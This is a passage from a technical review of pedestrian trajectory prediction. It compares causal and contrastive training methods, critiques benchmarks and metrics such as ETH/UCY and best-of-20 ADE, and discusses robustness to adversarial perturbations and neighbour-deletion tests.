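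Even inside the network, the target's past is not fully separated from the environment. Chen and colleagues compute the environment features from everyone's observed path, including the target's, so the counterfactual forecast can still contain information about the target's real past. In Causal-STGCNN, their version of Social-STGCNN, they replace the path features in the graph and keep only the weights between people. If the replacement is zeros, mixing people's features gives zeros whatever the weights are, so apart from the network's constant terms, little information about the neighbours reaches the counterfactual forecast.

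### Results on ETH/UCY

Chen and colleagues added the subtraction to Social-STGCNN and to STGAT, a recurrent predictor that combines people's features by graph attention. These are the average best-of-20 errors in metres over the five scenes:

| Model | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| STGAT, as originally published | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| STGAT, rerun by Chen and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Causal-STGAT, zeros | 0.40 | 0.77 |
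| Causal-STGAT, random | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Causal-STGAT, average | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Social-STGCNN, as originally published | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Social-STGCNN, rerun by Chen and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Causal-STGCNN, zeros | 0.43 | 0.66 |

The subtraction adds no parameters, because both runs use the same network. It made forecasting about 2% slower for STGAT and 7% slower for Social-STGCNN.

All three choices of x′ beat the rerun STGAT, and the best version lowered ADE by 7 centimetres. The rerun is the fairer comparison because it used the same settings and computing environment, but it did worse than the original STGAT paper reported. Compared with the published figures, the best version lowered ADE by only 3 centimetres, and the version that uses the average past did slightly worse.

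The results on UNIV, the scene that motivated the method, are weaker still. Causal-STGAT scored 0.52 and 1.10, the same as the published scores for plain STGAT. Causal-STGCNN scored 0.49 and 0.81, worse than the published 0.44 and 0.79 for Social-STGCNN. Causal-STGAT made its largest gain on the ETH scene, where ADE fell from 0.73 in the rerun to 0.60.

Other groups have had mixed results with the method. *Causal Intervention for Human Trajectory Prediction with Cross Attention Mechanism* (Ge, Song and Huang, 2023) reports ADEs of 0.47 for STGAT and 0.43 for Causal-STGAT from reruns of both models. *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting* (Liu, Cadei and colleagues, 2021) compares them on the HOTEL scene, with one forecast per person and five training runs per model. The average ADE was 0.536 metres without the subtraction and 0.512 with it, but the runs with subtraction varied by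 ±0.057, more than twice the gain. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) adds the intervention to AutoBots, a more accurate transformer model. Its ADE on ETH/UCY was about 0.52 metres without the intervention and 0.53 with it, and its forecasts of basketball players also became slightly worse. The method seems to help STGAT somewhat, but there is little evidence that it helps predictors in general.

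### Social NCE: learning from imagined near-collisions

Recordings of real crowds contain almost no collisions, so a network trained on them has few examples of what to avoid. Liu, Yan and Alahi create the missing examples. For a moment up to four steps (1.6 seconds) ahead, they place eight points in a ring around each neighbour's true position, 20 centimetres away, as negative examples of where the target pedestrian should not be. The positive example is the target's true position at that moment. They add a few centimetres of random noise to all these points.

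One small network turns the target's hidden state into a vector q, and another turns each position into a vector k. Training then makes q similar to the vector of the true position, k⁺, and dissimilar to those of the negatives. This is called contrastive training. For a single future step, the loss is:

L = −log [exp(q·k⁺/τ) / Σₙ exp(q·kₙ/τ)]

The sum covers the positive and all the negatives, and τ, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

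The woman has two neighbours, so there are 16 negatives. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 for her true position and 0.6 for each negative. The fraction is then 0.32 and the loss is 1.15. If training lowers the negatives' similarity to 0.2, the fraction rises to 0.96 and the loss falls to 0.04. This requires the hidden state to contain enough information to distinguish her future position from positions where she would bump into someone.

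Liu, Yan and Alahi add this loss to the usual accuracy loss. The added loss changes only the hidden state and does not directly penalise a predicted collision, so the decoder still has to use the extra information.

On ETH/UCY, the average collision rate fell from 4.70% to 2.96% for Social-STGCNN and from 1.37% to 0.93% for Trajectron++, a recurrent predictor. FDE hardly changed for either model. The paper gives the reductions in collision rate as 37.0% and 45.7%, but the second figure is an average of the five scenes' percentage reductions. Calculated from the average rates, as the first figure is, the reduction for Trajectron++ is 32%. The effect was smaller on TrajNet++, a benchmark of scenes chosen for their interactions, where Social LSTM's collision rate fell from 6.4% to 5.3%.

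The placement of the negatives affects the collision rate. In a simulated navigation test, a robot trained by imitation collided in 11.1% of trials. The rate rose to 18.6% with negatives scattered at random and fell to 3.4% with negatives close to the neighbours. Most random points are places where nobody would collide, and some are places the robot could reasonably have gone.

### Later causal methods

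Ge and colleagues argue that Chen and colleagues' subtraction does not remove confounding, because the model still learns from the ordinary statistical relation between past and future. They use back-door adjustment, a standard way to handle a confounder when its values are known. It makes a forecast for each type of environment s and averages the forecasts by how common each type is overall:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σᵢ P(Y | X, sᵢ) P(sᵢ)

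Suppose people who have been walking straight turn left 50% of the time in crowded scenes and 10% of the time in quiet ones, and 80% of the straight walkers in the training data were in crowds. An ordinary predictor learns that a straight walker has a 42% chance of turning left. If crowded and quiet scenes are equally common overall, back-door adjustment weights them equally and gives 30%.

No complete list of social environment types exists, so Ge and colleagues represent them with 32 learned vectors, each with equal weight. This lowered STGAT's ADE from 0.47 to 0.42 metres, while an ordinary attention layer in the same place made no difference. They attribute the improvement to the causal intervention, but their method is only loosely linked to the back-door adjustment formula. Nothing ties the learned vectors to real environments, and their attention layer weights the vectors according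 to the target's own features, whereas the weights in back-door adjustment must not depend on the past.

Liu, Cadei and colleagues object that counterfactual questions about an individual case are generally harder to answer than questions about interventions. They add that training usually merges recordings from different places, which discards information about which patterns hold everywhere. They keep the recordings separate by place and penalize the gradient of each place's error with respect to the decoder. When that gradient is close to zero for every place, a small change to the decoder would barely reduce the error in any of them, so the decoder is unlikely to depend on patterns specific to one place. On HOTEL, this method gave an ADE of 0.457 metres, compared with 0.536 for ordinary training.

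Rahimi and colleagues use a simulator to generate counterfactuals. They remove one neighbour, rerun the scene and measure how much the target's path changes. They train the network so that its internal representation of the scene changes more when a more influential neighbour is removed. Combined with ordinary training on real recordings, this lowered AutoBots' ADE on ETH/UCY from 0.517 to 0.494 metres. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they have a counterfactual outcome to train against, though it is only as realistic as the simulator.

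Other methods separate features that are stable across environments from features that vary. *Generative Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Motion Forecasting* (2023) combines this separation with back-door adjustment, and *CaDeT* (Pourkeshavarz, 2024) applies the idea to driving data.

Two papers from 2025 combine several of these ideas. The model in *Beyond Patterns* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the paths of all kinds of road users. It uses a diffusion model to generate varied versions of the map features, averages the forecasts over them, and subtracts a forecast made with the observed past replaced by zeros. For pedestrians in the ApolloScape driving dataset, its ADE was marginally better than the best competing model's (0.614 against 0.618 metres) and its FDE was slightly worse (1.22 against 1.19 metres).

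*Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning for Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) reports an ADE of 0.17 metres and an FDE of 0.24 metres on ETH/UCY, lower than the other leading models. Its causal module is almost the same attention layer as Ge and colleagues', but it uses "counterfactual" in a different sense, for sampling places where the pedestrian could walk next and relating them to the pedestrian's motion so far. The model also uses body keypoints from video and information about the scene, so these scores don't isolate the contribution of the causal parts.

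Researchers also use imagined events to test models after training. In one task from *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a pedestrian steps onto a crossing in front of a turning car, and the driving model has to predict the car's path in response.

### Would relying less on neighbours stop an attacker?

None of the results above comes from an adversarial test. Chen and colleagues measured only accuracy and speed, and Liu, Yan and Alahi used undisturbed inputs when they measured collisions in their main experiments.

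The closest evidence comes from tests with noise. Liu, Cadei and colleagues gave STGAT an extra input, a noise level that rose with the curvature of the path. At test time they raised it to as much as eight times the highest setting used in training. Plain STGAT's ADE reached 3.0 metres, and the version with Chen and colleagues' subtraction was only a little better, at about 2.5. The invariance penalty kept the error much lower. Wang and colleagues also found that their model was more robust than its competitors to noise and missing frames when forecasting the paths of vehicles. But both studies set the disturbance by formula or at random, and the results for D-Pool showed that a test with noise can greatly understate the damage from an attack.

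There is a reasonable argument that subtraction should help against an attacker who controls a neighbour. The effect of a small change in that neighbour's path Xⱼ is now a difference too:

∂Y_causal/∂Xⱼ = ∂f(X, E)/∂Xⱼ − ∂f(x′, E)/∂Xⱼ

If the oncoming man moves 5 centimetres, the woman's ordinary forecast might shift 40 centimetres to the left. If her counterfactual forecast also shifts left, by 30 centimetres, her final forecast moves by only 10 centimetres. But if the counterfactual forecast shifts 30 centimetres to the right, the final forecast moves by 70 centimetres, and the training loss does not rule this out.

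The method could make a model more vulnerable to an attacker who changes the target's own path, as Saadatnejad and colleagues do. The imagined past x′ stays fixed during the attack, so the second run cancels little of the change. The method is also designed to make the forecast depend more on the target's past, including the last observed position, where a small change can be especially damaging. A white-box attacker can compute gradients through both runs and still use PGD.

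Relying less on neighbours may also be the wrong aim. Rahimi and colleagues found in simulated crowds that recent predictors underestimate how much neighbours matter, especially those who affect the target only through a third person. If a predictor takes too little account of an oncoming pedestrian, the path it forecasts can collide with that pedestrian even without an attack. Chen and colleagues report lower displacement errors but not collision rates, so their method may have increased or reduced collisions.

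Social NCE makes the hidden state carry more information about where neighbours will be. This should help the forecast avoid them, but it may also give an attacker who controls a neighbour more influence over the forecast. Social NCE adds imagined collisions only as future positions and leaves the observed paths unchanged, so unlike adversarial training it does not train the network on altered inputs.

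A direct test would be to attack STGAT and Causal-STGAT with the same budget, first by altering a neighbour's path and then by altering the target's. Causal-STGAT could well do better than STGAT in the first case and worse in the second.

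## Datasets and error measures, and what they leave out

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from ETH/UCY, a small benchmark on which researchers usually score a model by the best of its 20 forecasts. On this benchmark, a rule that ignores every neighbour has beaten networks built to model interaction. Both the recordings and the scoring help explain this result.

### ETH/UCY

ETH/UCY combines two sets of overhead recordings of pedestrians outdoors. The ETH recordings supply the scenes ETH and HOTEL, and the UCY recordings supply UNIV, ZARA1 and ZARA2. *EgoTraj* (2026) reports a total of 1,536 tracked pedestrians and criticises the benchmark for its limited variety of scenes.

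The usual leave-one-scene-out average gives all five scenes equal weight, although some are far more crowded than others. *Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 25.7 people per 20-step sequence (eight observed positions and twelve to forecast) at UNIV and 1.4 at ETH. More than half of the ETH sequences must therefore contain just one person, with no interaction to predict.

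The number of test examples makes the benchmark look larger than it is. A window that slides along the recording one step at a time turns one long walk into many overlapping examples. Weng and colleagues count 34,161 examples, about 22 for each pedestrian.

### The Stanford Drone Dataset

The Stanford Drone Dataset (SDD) consists of overhead video of pedestrians, cyclists, skateboarders and cars on a university campus. Researchers report prediction errors on SDD in pixels. The distance a pixel covers on the ground depends on the drone's height, so an average displacement error (ADE) of 8 pixels has no fixed value in metres.

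Two papers that report SDD scores may have used quite different data. *Social Graph Mamba* (2026) describes eight scenes and uses the split from TrajNet, an earlier benchmark. *Encore* (2026) divides the dataset into 60 clips and picks 36 at random for training, 12 for validation and 12 for testing. Because the 60 clips come from eight places, a model tested this way has almost certainly trained on some of the places in its test set.

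The TrajNet split keeps only pedestrians and averages 1.5 people per sequence. The mean collision rate rounded to zero for every model that Weng and colleagues tested on it, so a good score there is little evidence that a model has learned to avoid collisions.

### TrajNet++

Four of the top five methods on TrajNet did not model interaction, Kothari and colleagues report. They argue that a network cannot learn interaction from scenes in which people mostly stand still or walk straight. Their own benchmark, TrajNet++, combines ETH/UCY with three other sets of recordings, including one from train stations, and adds simulated crowds. It sorts scenes by what the target does:

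| Category | Rule | Real test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Static | The target travels less than 1 metre | 104 |
| Linear | A Kalman filter, which extends the target's current motion, ends within 0.5 metres of the true final position | 715 |
| Interacting | The path is not linear, and the target follows someone, meets someone head-on, walks beside someone or has someone within 5 metres ahead | 1,676 |
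| Non-interacting | All other scenes | 651 |

These rules use only positions and directions, so they can misclassify pedestrians' movements. A man who turns towards a shop counts as interacting if someone happens to be 4 metres in front of him. If a woman walks straight on because an oncoming man steps aside for her, her path is still classed as linear.

TrajNet++ reports both kinds of collision rate, calling the one between forecast paths Col-I and the one against the neighbours' true paths Col-II. These are results for the interacting scenes, with one forecast per person:

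| Model | ADE | Col-I | Col-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0.87 | 16.2% | 22.1% |
| Social force model | 0.89 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| LSTM without pooling | 0.60 | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| Maximum, as in Social GAN | 0.57 | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Grid, as in Social LSTM | 0.53 | 6.7% | 13.5% |
| Directional pooling | 0.56 | 5.4% | 13.0% |

The four networks differ in ADE by only 7 centimetres, but the lowest Col-I is less than half the highest, so comparing them on ADE alone would miss most of the difference.

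The social force model's forecasts never collide with one another, so its Col-I is zero. Its Col-II is 13.1%, the share of scenes in which the target's forecast collides with a neighbour's true path. Suppose the model forecasts that the woman and the oncoming man will each step to their own left, but each steps right instead. The two forecasts avoid each other, so Col-I counts no collision. But the woman's forecast is on the same side as the man's true path, so Col-II may count one. A low Col-I therefore shows that the forecasts are compatible with one another, but not that they are correct.

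### Larger and more varied recordings

Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, released recordings from eight sites in five countries. With 72,100 trajectories and more than 43 hours of overhead tracking, the dataset is about 60 times as long as ETH/UCY. They trained five existing models on ETH/UCY and tested them on both datasets. These are the best-of-20 ADEs in metres:

| Model | ETH/UCY | ACME | ACME, moving people only |
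|---|---|---|---|
| Social GAN (2018) | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| AgentFormer (2021) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| SGNet (2022) | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| TUTR (2023) | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| MoFlow (2025) | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

SGNet almost matches the best models on ETH/UCY, but on ACME it is nearly as inaccurate as Social GAN. Many people in ACME stand still, which makes them easy to forecast, and excluding them raises MoFlow's error from 0.31 to 0.54 metres. The ETH/UCY column includes stationary people, so it is not directly comparable with the last column, but errors rise in the new places even when stationary people are included.

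*EgoTraj* introduces first-person recordings, because overhead cameras don't show where people look. Golchoubian and colleagues call for more recordings of pedestrians and vehicles together in spaces without the structure of ordinary roads. TrajNet++ has a public leaderboard through AIcrowd's *Trajnet++ (A Trajectory Forecasting Challenge)*, and so does JRDB, a dataset of about 3,500 trajectories recorded indoors and outdoors. But Marpally and colleagues observe that many studies still rely mainly on ETH/UCY.

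### The best current scores

In May 2026, *Encore* reported a best-of-20 ADE of 0.17 metres and an FDE of 0.28 metres on ETH/UCY, and 6.11 and 9.84 pixels on SDD. Two models from 2025, Resonance and Reverberation, have the same rounded scores on ETH/UCY. The counterfactual model that also uses video keypoints has a lower FDE, 0.24 metres. ADE has barely improved since 2024, when a model called UPDD reached 0.17 metres.

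*Encore* describes the datasets as a bottleneck and points to annotation noise in the ETH and HOTEL scenes. Its main new component forecasts, from the target pedestrian's point of view, how the neighbours will move. Removing that component changes the average displacement error (ADE) by less than 1 centimetre in every ETH/UCY scene, and the model does slightly better without it in two of the five.

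Errors are higher for a single forecast than for the best of 20. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (October 2026) reports an ADE of 0.29 metres and an FDE of 0.51 metres on ETH/UCY, compared with 0.44 and 0.75 for Social-STGCNN. The Social-STGCNN figures are best-of-20 scores, so the comparison probably understates the newer model's advantage.

### Neural networks against a straight line

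Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, tested whether neural networks could beat a rule with nothing to train. The constant velocity model takes the target's last observed step and repeats it:

p̂(t + k) = p(t) + k · [p(t) − p(t − 1)], for k = 1, …, 12

Here p(t) is the last observed position. The rule ignores all the neighbours and six of the eight observed positions. To produce 20 forecasts, Schöller and colleagues turned the last step by random angles with a standard deviation of 25 degrees, which gives a fan of straight lines. These are the average errors in metres on ETH/UCY:

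| Model | Forecasts drawn | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| RED, a recurrent network without neighbours | 1 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| SR-LSTM, which models interaction | 1 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Constant velocity with random angles | 20 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Social GAN, version without pooling | 20 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Much of the straight-line model's lead over RED comes from HOTEL, where it was 20 centimetres more accurate. Its lead was at most 2 centimetres in any other scene. Social GAN was more accurate than the fan at UNIV, ZARA1 and ZARA2, but much less accurate at ETH and HOTEL.

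Schöller and colleagues traced the HOTEL problem to the direction of walking. Most paths there run vertically in the dataset's coordinates, but the networks had learned the mostly horizontal pattern of the other scenes. A version of RED trained on absolute positions had an ADE of 1.59 metres at HOTEL. Training on relative motion, with each path turned by a random angle, cut this to 0.30 metres. RED's average over all five scenes was then 0.41 metres, still slightly worse than the straight-line prediction. Kothari and colleagues warn that researchers can wrongly credit the benefit of such rotations to a better interaction module.

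Two further experiments tested which inputs mattered. RED's error was about the same with only the last step of the target's path (0.40 metres) as with the full history (0.41 metres). When Schöller and colleagues added the past paths of the 12 nearest neighbours, the error rose to 0.45 metres. It was still 0.44 metres with the neighbours' true future paths, which no real predictor could have.

One paper concludes that interactions between pedestrians are too complex to predict and usually have little effect on where people walk. The benchmark results fit the second claim, but the evidence doesn't fully support the first. The paper tested only two fairly simple networks and averaged their errors over all pedestrians, including many who had nobody to avoid. On TrajNet++'s interacting scenes, Social LSTM's grid lowered average displacement error (ADE) from 0.60 to 0.53 metres. A single-forecast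 score of 0.29 metres, reported in October 2026, is also well below the 0.39 metres for a straight-line forecast, although the papers reporting these two scores may have prepared the data differently.

### What best-of-20 rewards

The fan of straight lines does well partly because it covers many directions. Kothari and colleagues point out that evenly spread forecasts can score well under best-of-20 even if they do not depend on the observed scene, and recommend drawing three forecasts instead. Drawing more forecasts can by itself lower the error. On nuScenes, a driving dataset, *Encore*'s ADE for vehicles falls from 1.24 metres with five forecasts to 0.99 with ten.

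A robot or car cannot tell which of its forecasts is best, because it does not yet know the true path. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) therefore averages the error over 20 forecasts instead of taking the smallest. For the SingularTrajectory model on the ETH scene, averaging raises the average displacement error (ADE) from 0.35 to 1.47 metres and the final displacement error (FDE) from 0.42 to 2.78 metres.

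The average also penalises a model for reflecting real uncertainty. If the woman is equally likely to pass the man on either side, about half of a good model's forecasts should miss the path she took, which explains some of the increase. But a final error of nearly 3 metres, after a walk of perhaps 6 metres, suggests that many of the forecasts would be of little use to a planner.

### Accurate people in impossible scenes

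Best-of-20 usually picks the best forecast separately for each person. Weng and colleagues argue that this hides whether a model can forecast a whole scene. Many predictors draw joint samples, each containing one path for everyone. If eₙ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the average displacement error for person n in sample k, the usual score and their joint version (JADE) are:

ADE = (1/N) Σₙ minₖ eₙ⁽ᵏ⁾

JADE = minₖ (1/N) Σₙ eₙ⁽ᵏ⁾

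ADE and JADE differ only in the order of two steps. ADE finds each person's best sample and then averages the errors over people, while JADE averages over people first and then finds the best sample, so everyone's path has to come from the same sample.

Suppose the woman walks east along a line 0.6 metres south of the middle of the pavement, while the oncoming man walks west along a line 0.6 metres north of it. They pass safely, 1.2 metres apart. A model draws two joint samples with the right speeds but these lines:

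| Sample | Woman's line | Man's line | Her error | His error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 m south | 0.6 m south | 0.1 m | 1.2 m |
| B | 0.6 m north | 0.5 m north | 1.2 m | 0.1 m |

In both samples the two people pass within 10 centimetres of each other, which counts as a collision. The usual ADE is still an excellent 0.1 metres, because it is calculated from her path in sample A and his in sample B. JADE is 0.65 metres, because one person's path is badly wrong in each sample.

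With more people, the scope for mixing grows quickly. Twenty samples of three people allow 20³, or 8,000, combinations, although the model forecast only 20 scenes. Weng and colleagues reran several models on ETH/UCY with both scores. The collision rate here is the share of people, not scenes, whose forecast comes within 20 centimetres of another person's, averaged over all 20 samples:

| Model | ADE | JADE | Collision rate |
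|---|---|---|---|
| Social GAN | 0.528 | 0.589 | 7.1% |
| MemoNet, which draws on stored examples | 0.219 | 0.428 | 9.2% |
| AgentFormer | 0.233 | 0.384 | 6.3% |
| AgentFormer with joint training | 0.245 | 0.357 | 5.4% |
| Recorded paths | – | – | 0.5% |

MemoNet has the lowest ADE but a higher collision rate than Social GAN, whose ADE is more than twice as large. Weng and colleagues describe joint errors as about twice the usual ones. In their results for existing models, using joint errors raises ADE by 12% for Social GAN and by up to 95% for MemoNet. The increase is greatest in crowds, and at UNIV MemoNet's error rises from 0.24 to 0.69 metres.

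The last version of AgentFormer has the same design, but its training also rewards the best joint sample. It has fewer collisions and a lower JADE, but its ordinary ADE is about 1 centimetre higher. A developer who compared only the usual scores would have rejected the change. JADE still measures only the best of the 20 samples, so developers also need a measure such as the collision rate to assess the other 19.

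### Why published tables disagree

Social GAN's best-of-20 ADE on ETH/UCY is 0.58 metres in its own paper, 0.53 in Weng and colleagues' rerun, 0.34 in Marpally and colleagues' and 0.32 in Schöller and colleagues'. Part of the spread comes from different versions of the model, since Schöller and colleagues used improved weights that its developers released later. They also kept paths with as few as two future positions, where most papers require twelve, and they count 1,950 pedestrians in the five scenes, compared with 1,536 in *EgoTraj*. Errors are small over the first two steps, so including the shorter paths tends to lower the average.

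Some published scores are wrong. Weng and colleagues found that the original Trajectron++ results were affected by data snooping, meaning the model had access to information it should not have had. After they corrected the code, its ADE rose from 0.20 to 0.32 metres. *A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition* (Chen, Li and colleagues, August 2026) still lists the old figure, while *Seeing Beyond the Next Step* (November 2026) uses corrected ones. AgentFormer has an ADE of 0.18 metres in *Encore*'s comparison, but 0.23 in the reruns by Weng and colleagues and by Marpally and colleagues.

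Other differences come from the inputs. View Vertically, one of the models in Weng and colleagues' comparison, originally used a different sampling rate for the ETH scene and a slightly different split of HOTEL. If positions are closer together in time, 12 steps cover less walking and the errors shrink. Y-Net, another model in the comparison, originally used a map of the scene, and its ADE rose from 0.18 to 0.26 metres without it. TrajNet++ gives models nine observed positions instead of eight, so its scores reflect a slightly different task as well as harder scenes.

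*Ozone* (2026), which describes a shared software platform for transport research, illustrates how much preprocessing can affect results. Its developers reran five published trajectory-prediction studies with the original code. Two came within 5% of the published results, and the other three differed by 8% to 22% because of undocumented preprocessing. On an ADE of 0.17 metres, that would be 1 to 4 centimetres, more than the gap between most of the leading models. When the developers retrained all five on one standard pipeline, the results agreed to within 3%.

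### What a low ADE can show

A low average displacement error (ADE) on a single forecast is good evidence that a model predicts ordinary walking accurately in places like the test scenes. A low best-of-20 ADE is weaker evidence, because it requires only one good forecast among 20. Either measure can help compare models that the same researchers ran on the same data.

Low forecast error on a dataset doesn't show that a model accounts for how people respond to one another. When a pedestrian has a clear path ahead, a network that predicts how her neighbours will move and a rule that extends her last step may give the same forecast. To tell them apart, researchers have to test scenes where the neighbours affect her path, or alter the input data about the neighbours and check whether the forecast changes.

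An average is also a poor guide to the worst cases. An ADE of 0.17 metres could come from 95 scenes with an error of 0.10 metres and five with an error of 1.50 metres. All of these errors are measured on undisturbed recordings, whereas an attacker searches for slightly altered inputs that no recording contains. Certified error measures address this by bounding the error for every perturbation up to a given size.

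The constant velocity model shows how much accuracy and robustness can differ. Suppose an attacker moves the woman's last observed position 4 centimetres to the left. The forecast starts 4 centimetres too far left and drifts another 4 centimetres at each of the 12 steps, so it ends 52 centimetres off. With the 20-centimetre maximum shift that Saadatnejad and colleagues allowed, it can end 2.6 metres off. The model ignores her neighbours, so an attacker can't change the forecast by manipulating their positions, but it can also predict that she will walk straight into them.

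## Experiments that remove or change neighbours

Researchers can test whether a trained predictor uses information about neighbours by removing or replacing people in a scene, running the same model again and comparing the results. Chen and colleagues' subtraction changes an input as part of training, but most of these tests leave the trained model unchanged, and no attacker chooses the changes. The findings seem to conflict. Pedestrian predictors lost almost no accuracy when researchers removed every neighbour, but driving predictors' forecasts often shifted when researchers removed road users who should not have mattered.

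### Dividing the credit between inputs

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, measured how much of a model's accuracy comes from each input. Leaving out one input at a time can mislead. If two people standing side by side block the woman's way, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit, although together they determine where she goes. Makansi and colleagues therefore used the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a shared payoff among players by considering every combination of them. For one input i out of n:

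φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's performance when it has only the inputs in S. If v is minus the forecast error, a positive φᵢ means input i makes the forecast more accurate. φᵢ equals the average improvement from adding input i when the inputs are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

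Take two inputs, the woman's own past path and the oncoming man. Suppose these are the errors of her forecast:

| Inputs available | Error |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3.0 m |
| Her past only | 0.8 m |
| The man only | 2.8 m |
| Both | 0.4 m |

Adding her past first reduces the error by 2.2 metres, and adding the man then reduces it by another 0.4. In the opposite order, the man reduces it by 0.2 metres and her past by 2.4. Averaged over both orders, her past accounts for 2.3 metres and the man for 0.3, which add up to the full improvement of 2.6 metres. An exact calculation requires running the model on every combination of inputs, and 10 inputs have 1,024 combinations.

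Makansi and colleagues remove the target's past by replacing it with the path of someone standing still. They remove a neighbour by cutting the link between the neighbour and the target inside the network. Because each scene has different neighbours, they take the highest credit given to any neighbour in each scene and average it over all scenes to get a social interaction score. A score close to zero means that even the most helpful neighbour hardly improves the forecast.

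### Pedestrians and basketball players

Makansi and colleagues tested Social-STGCNN, Trajectron++ and PECNet, which first forecasts the target's end point. They also built Trajectron++Edge, a variant with a separate link for each neighbour. The data came from ETH/UCY, SDD, the nuScenes driving dataset and SportVU, which records the movements of NBA basketball players and the ball.

On the first three datasets, the target's own past received almost all the credit, and the social interaction score was close to zero. Makansi and colleagues then added a random person from another moment or another scene, and this person received about as much credit as the real neighbours. In the basketball data, real players received clearly more credit than random ones.

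They also compared errors with and without all the neighbours. These are best-of-several ADEs. The units differ between datasets and sometimes between models, so only the two figures in a row are comparable:

| Model | Dataset | With neighbours | Without neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | ETH/UCY | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Trajectron++ | ETH/UCY | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| PECNet | SDD | 9.29 | 9.28 |
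| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| PECNet | SportVU | 7.95 | 9.78 |
| Trajectron++ | SportVU | 4.86 | 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge | SportVU | 4.78 | 7.49 |

Makansi and colleagues conclude that recent methods are unable to use information from neighbours on the common benchmarks. "Unable" is too strong if it refers to the designs, because the same designs do use neighbours on basketball data. More likely, learning about interaction did little to improve the networks' predictions on the pedestrian recordings. Makansi and colleagues also caution that a low attribution score for neighbours doesn't prove that neighbours have no influence on real people, since the model may have failed to learn that influence.

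Low credit also does not prove that neighbours have no influence on the forecast. Suppose removing the oncoming man moves the woman's forecast from 0.3 metres left of her true path to 0.3 metres right of it. The forecast has moved 0.6 metres, but its error is the same, so he gets no credit. Best-of-20 scoring can hide other changes in the forecast. Removing the neighbours left Social-STGCNN's ADE on ETH/UCY at 0.45 metres, but its negative log-likelihood, which scores the whole predicted distribution, worsened slightly from −1.05 to −0.95.

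### Deleting road users who should not matter

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, ran the opposite test on driving data, removing only the road users who seemed irrelevant. They asked people to watch 20-second scenes recorded by Waymo's driverless cars and mark every road user who would influence a human driver in the car's place. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as relevant if at least one of them marked it. Even so, only 13% of road users met this standard on average.

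Roelofs and colleagues then deleted everyone else and had three predictors forecast the driverless car's own path. If the labels are right, the car would have driven the same way without the deleted road users, so the forecast should not change. These are the best-of-6 ADEs in metres:

| Model | Before deletion | After deletion | Average size of change per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 (38%) |
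| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 (27%) |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 (26%) |

The average error rose by only 3% to 6%, because decreases in some scenes partly offset increases in others. Deletion made the forecast more accurate in 43% of scenes. The last column gives the average size of the changes, regardless of direction. In most scenes the error changed by less than 10 centimetres, but in some it changed by more than a metre, and in a few by as much as 8 metres. In one scene, the altered forecasts missed a right turn that the car later made. In another, some of the altered forecasts turned right in the middle of a straight road.

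The size of the effect depends heavily on how many road users are deleted. Across six versions of the models, deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the error by 13 centimetres per scene on average, nearly as much as deleting all the relevant ones (14.5 centimetres). When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the change was 5 centimetres, so the models do distinguish between the two groups to some extent. The figure for relevant road users is harder to interpret because the car might have driven differently without them, in which case the recorded path would no longer be the right answer.

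Overfitting is one likely cause. When Roelofs and colleagues increased the training data for one version of MultiPath++ from a tenth of the dataset to all of it, the average change per scene fell from 37% to 25% of the model's error.

### Simulated crowds with a known answer

Rahimi and colleagues also used their simulated crowds to test trained predictors. Their simulator, ORCA, moves 8 to 18 people in each scene by fixed rules. It has no randomness, so when the researchers removed someone and reran the scene, any change in the target's path came from that person's absence. The true effect of neighbour i, Eᵢ, is the average distance between the target's simulated paths with and without that neighbour.

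They sorted neighbours into three groups. Some have almost no effect on the target. Direct neighbours have a large effect, and the target sees them at some point. Indirect neighbours have a large effect even though the target never sees them. For example, an elderly man out of the target's sight may make another walker step aside, and that walker then makes the target slow down.

A good model's forecast should shift as far as the target's simulated path does. Rahimi and colleagues measure the difference as

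errorᵢ = | ‖Ŷ − Ŷ₋ᵢ‖ − Eᵢ |

where Ŷ₋ᵢ is the forecast without neighbour i. If removing someone moves the target's simulated path by 0.8 metres but the forecast by only 0.3, the error is 0.5 metres. Across six models, the average error was 0.02 to 0.05 metres for neighbours with no effect, 0.33 to 0.72 for direct neighbours and 0.35 to 0.72 for indirect ones. For AutoBots, which they examined more closely, most of the errors were underestimates.

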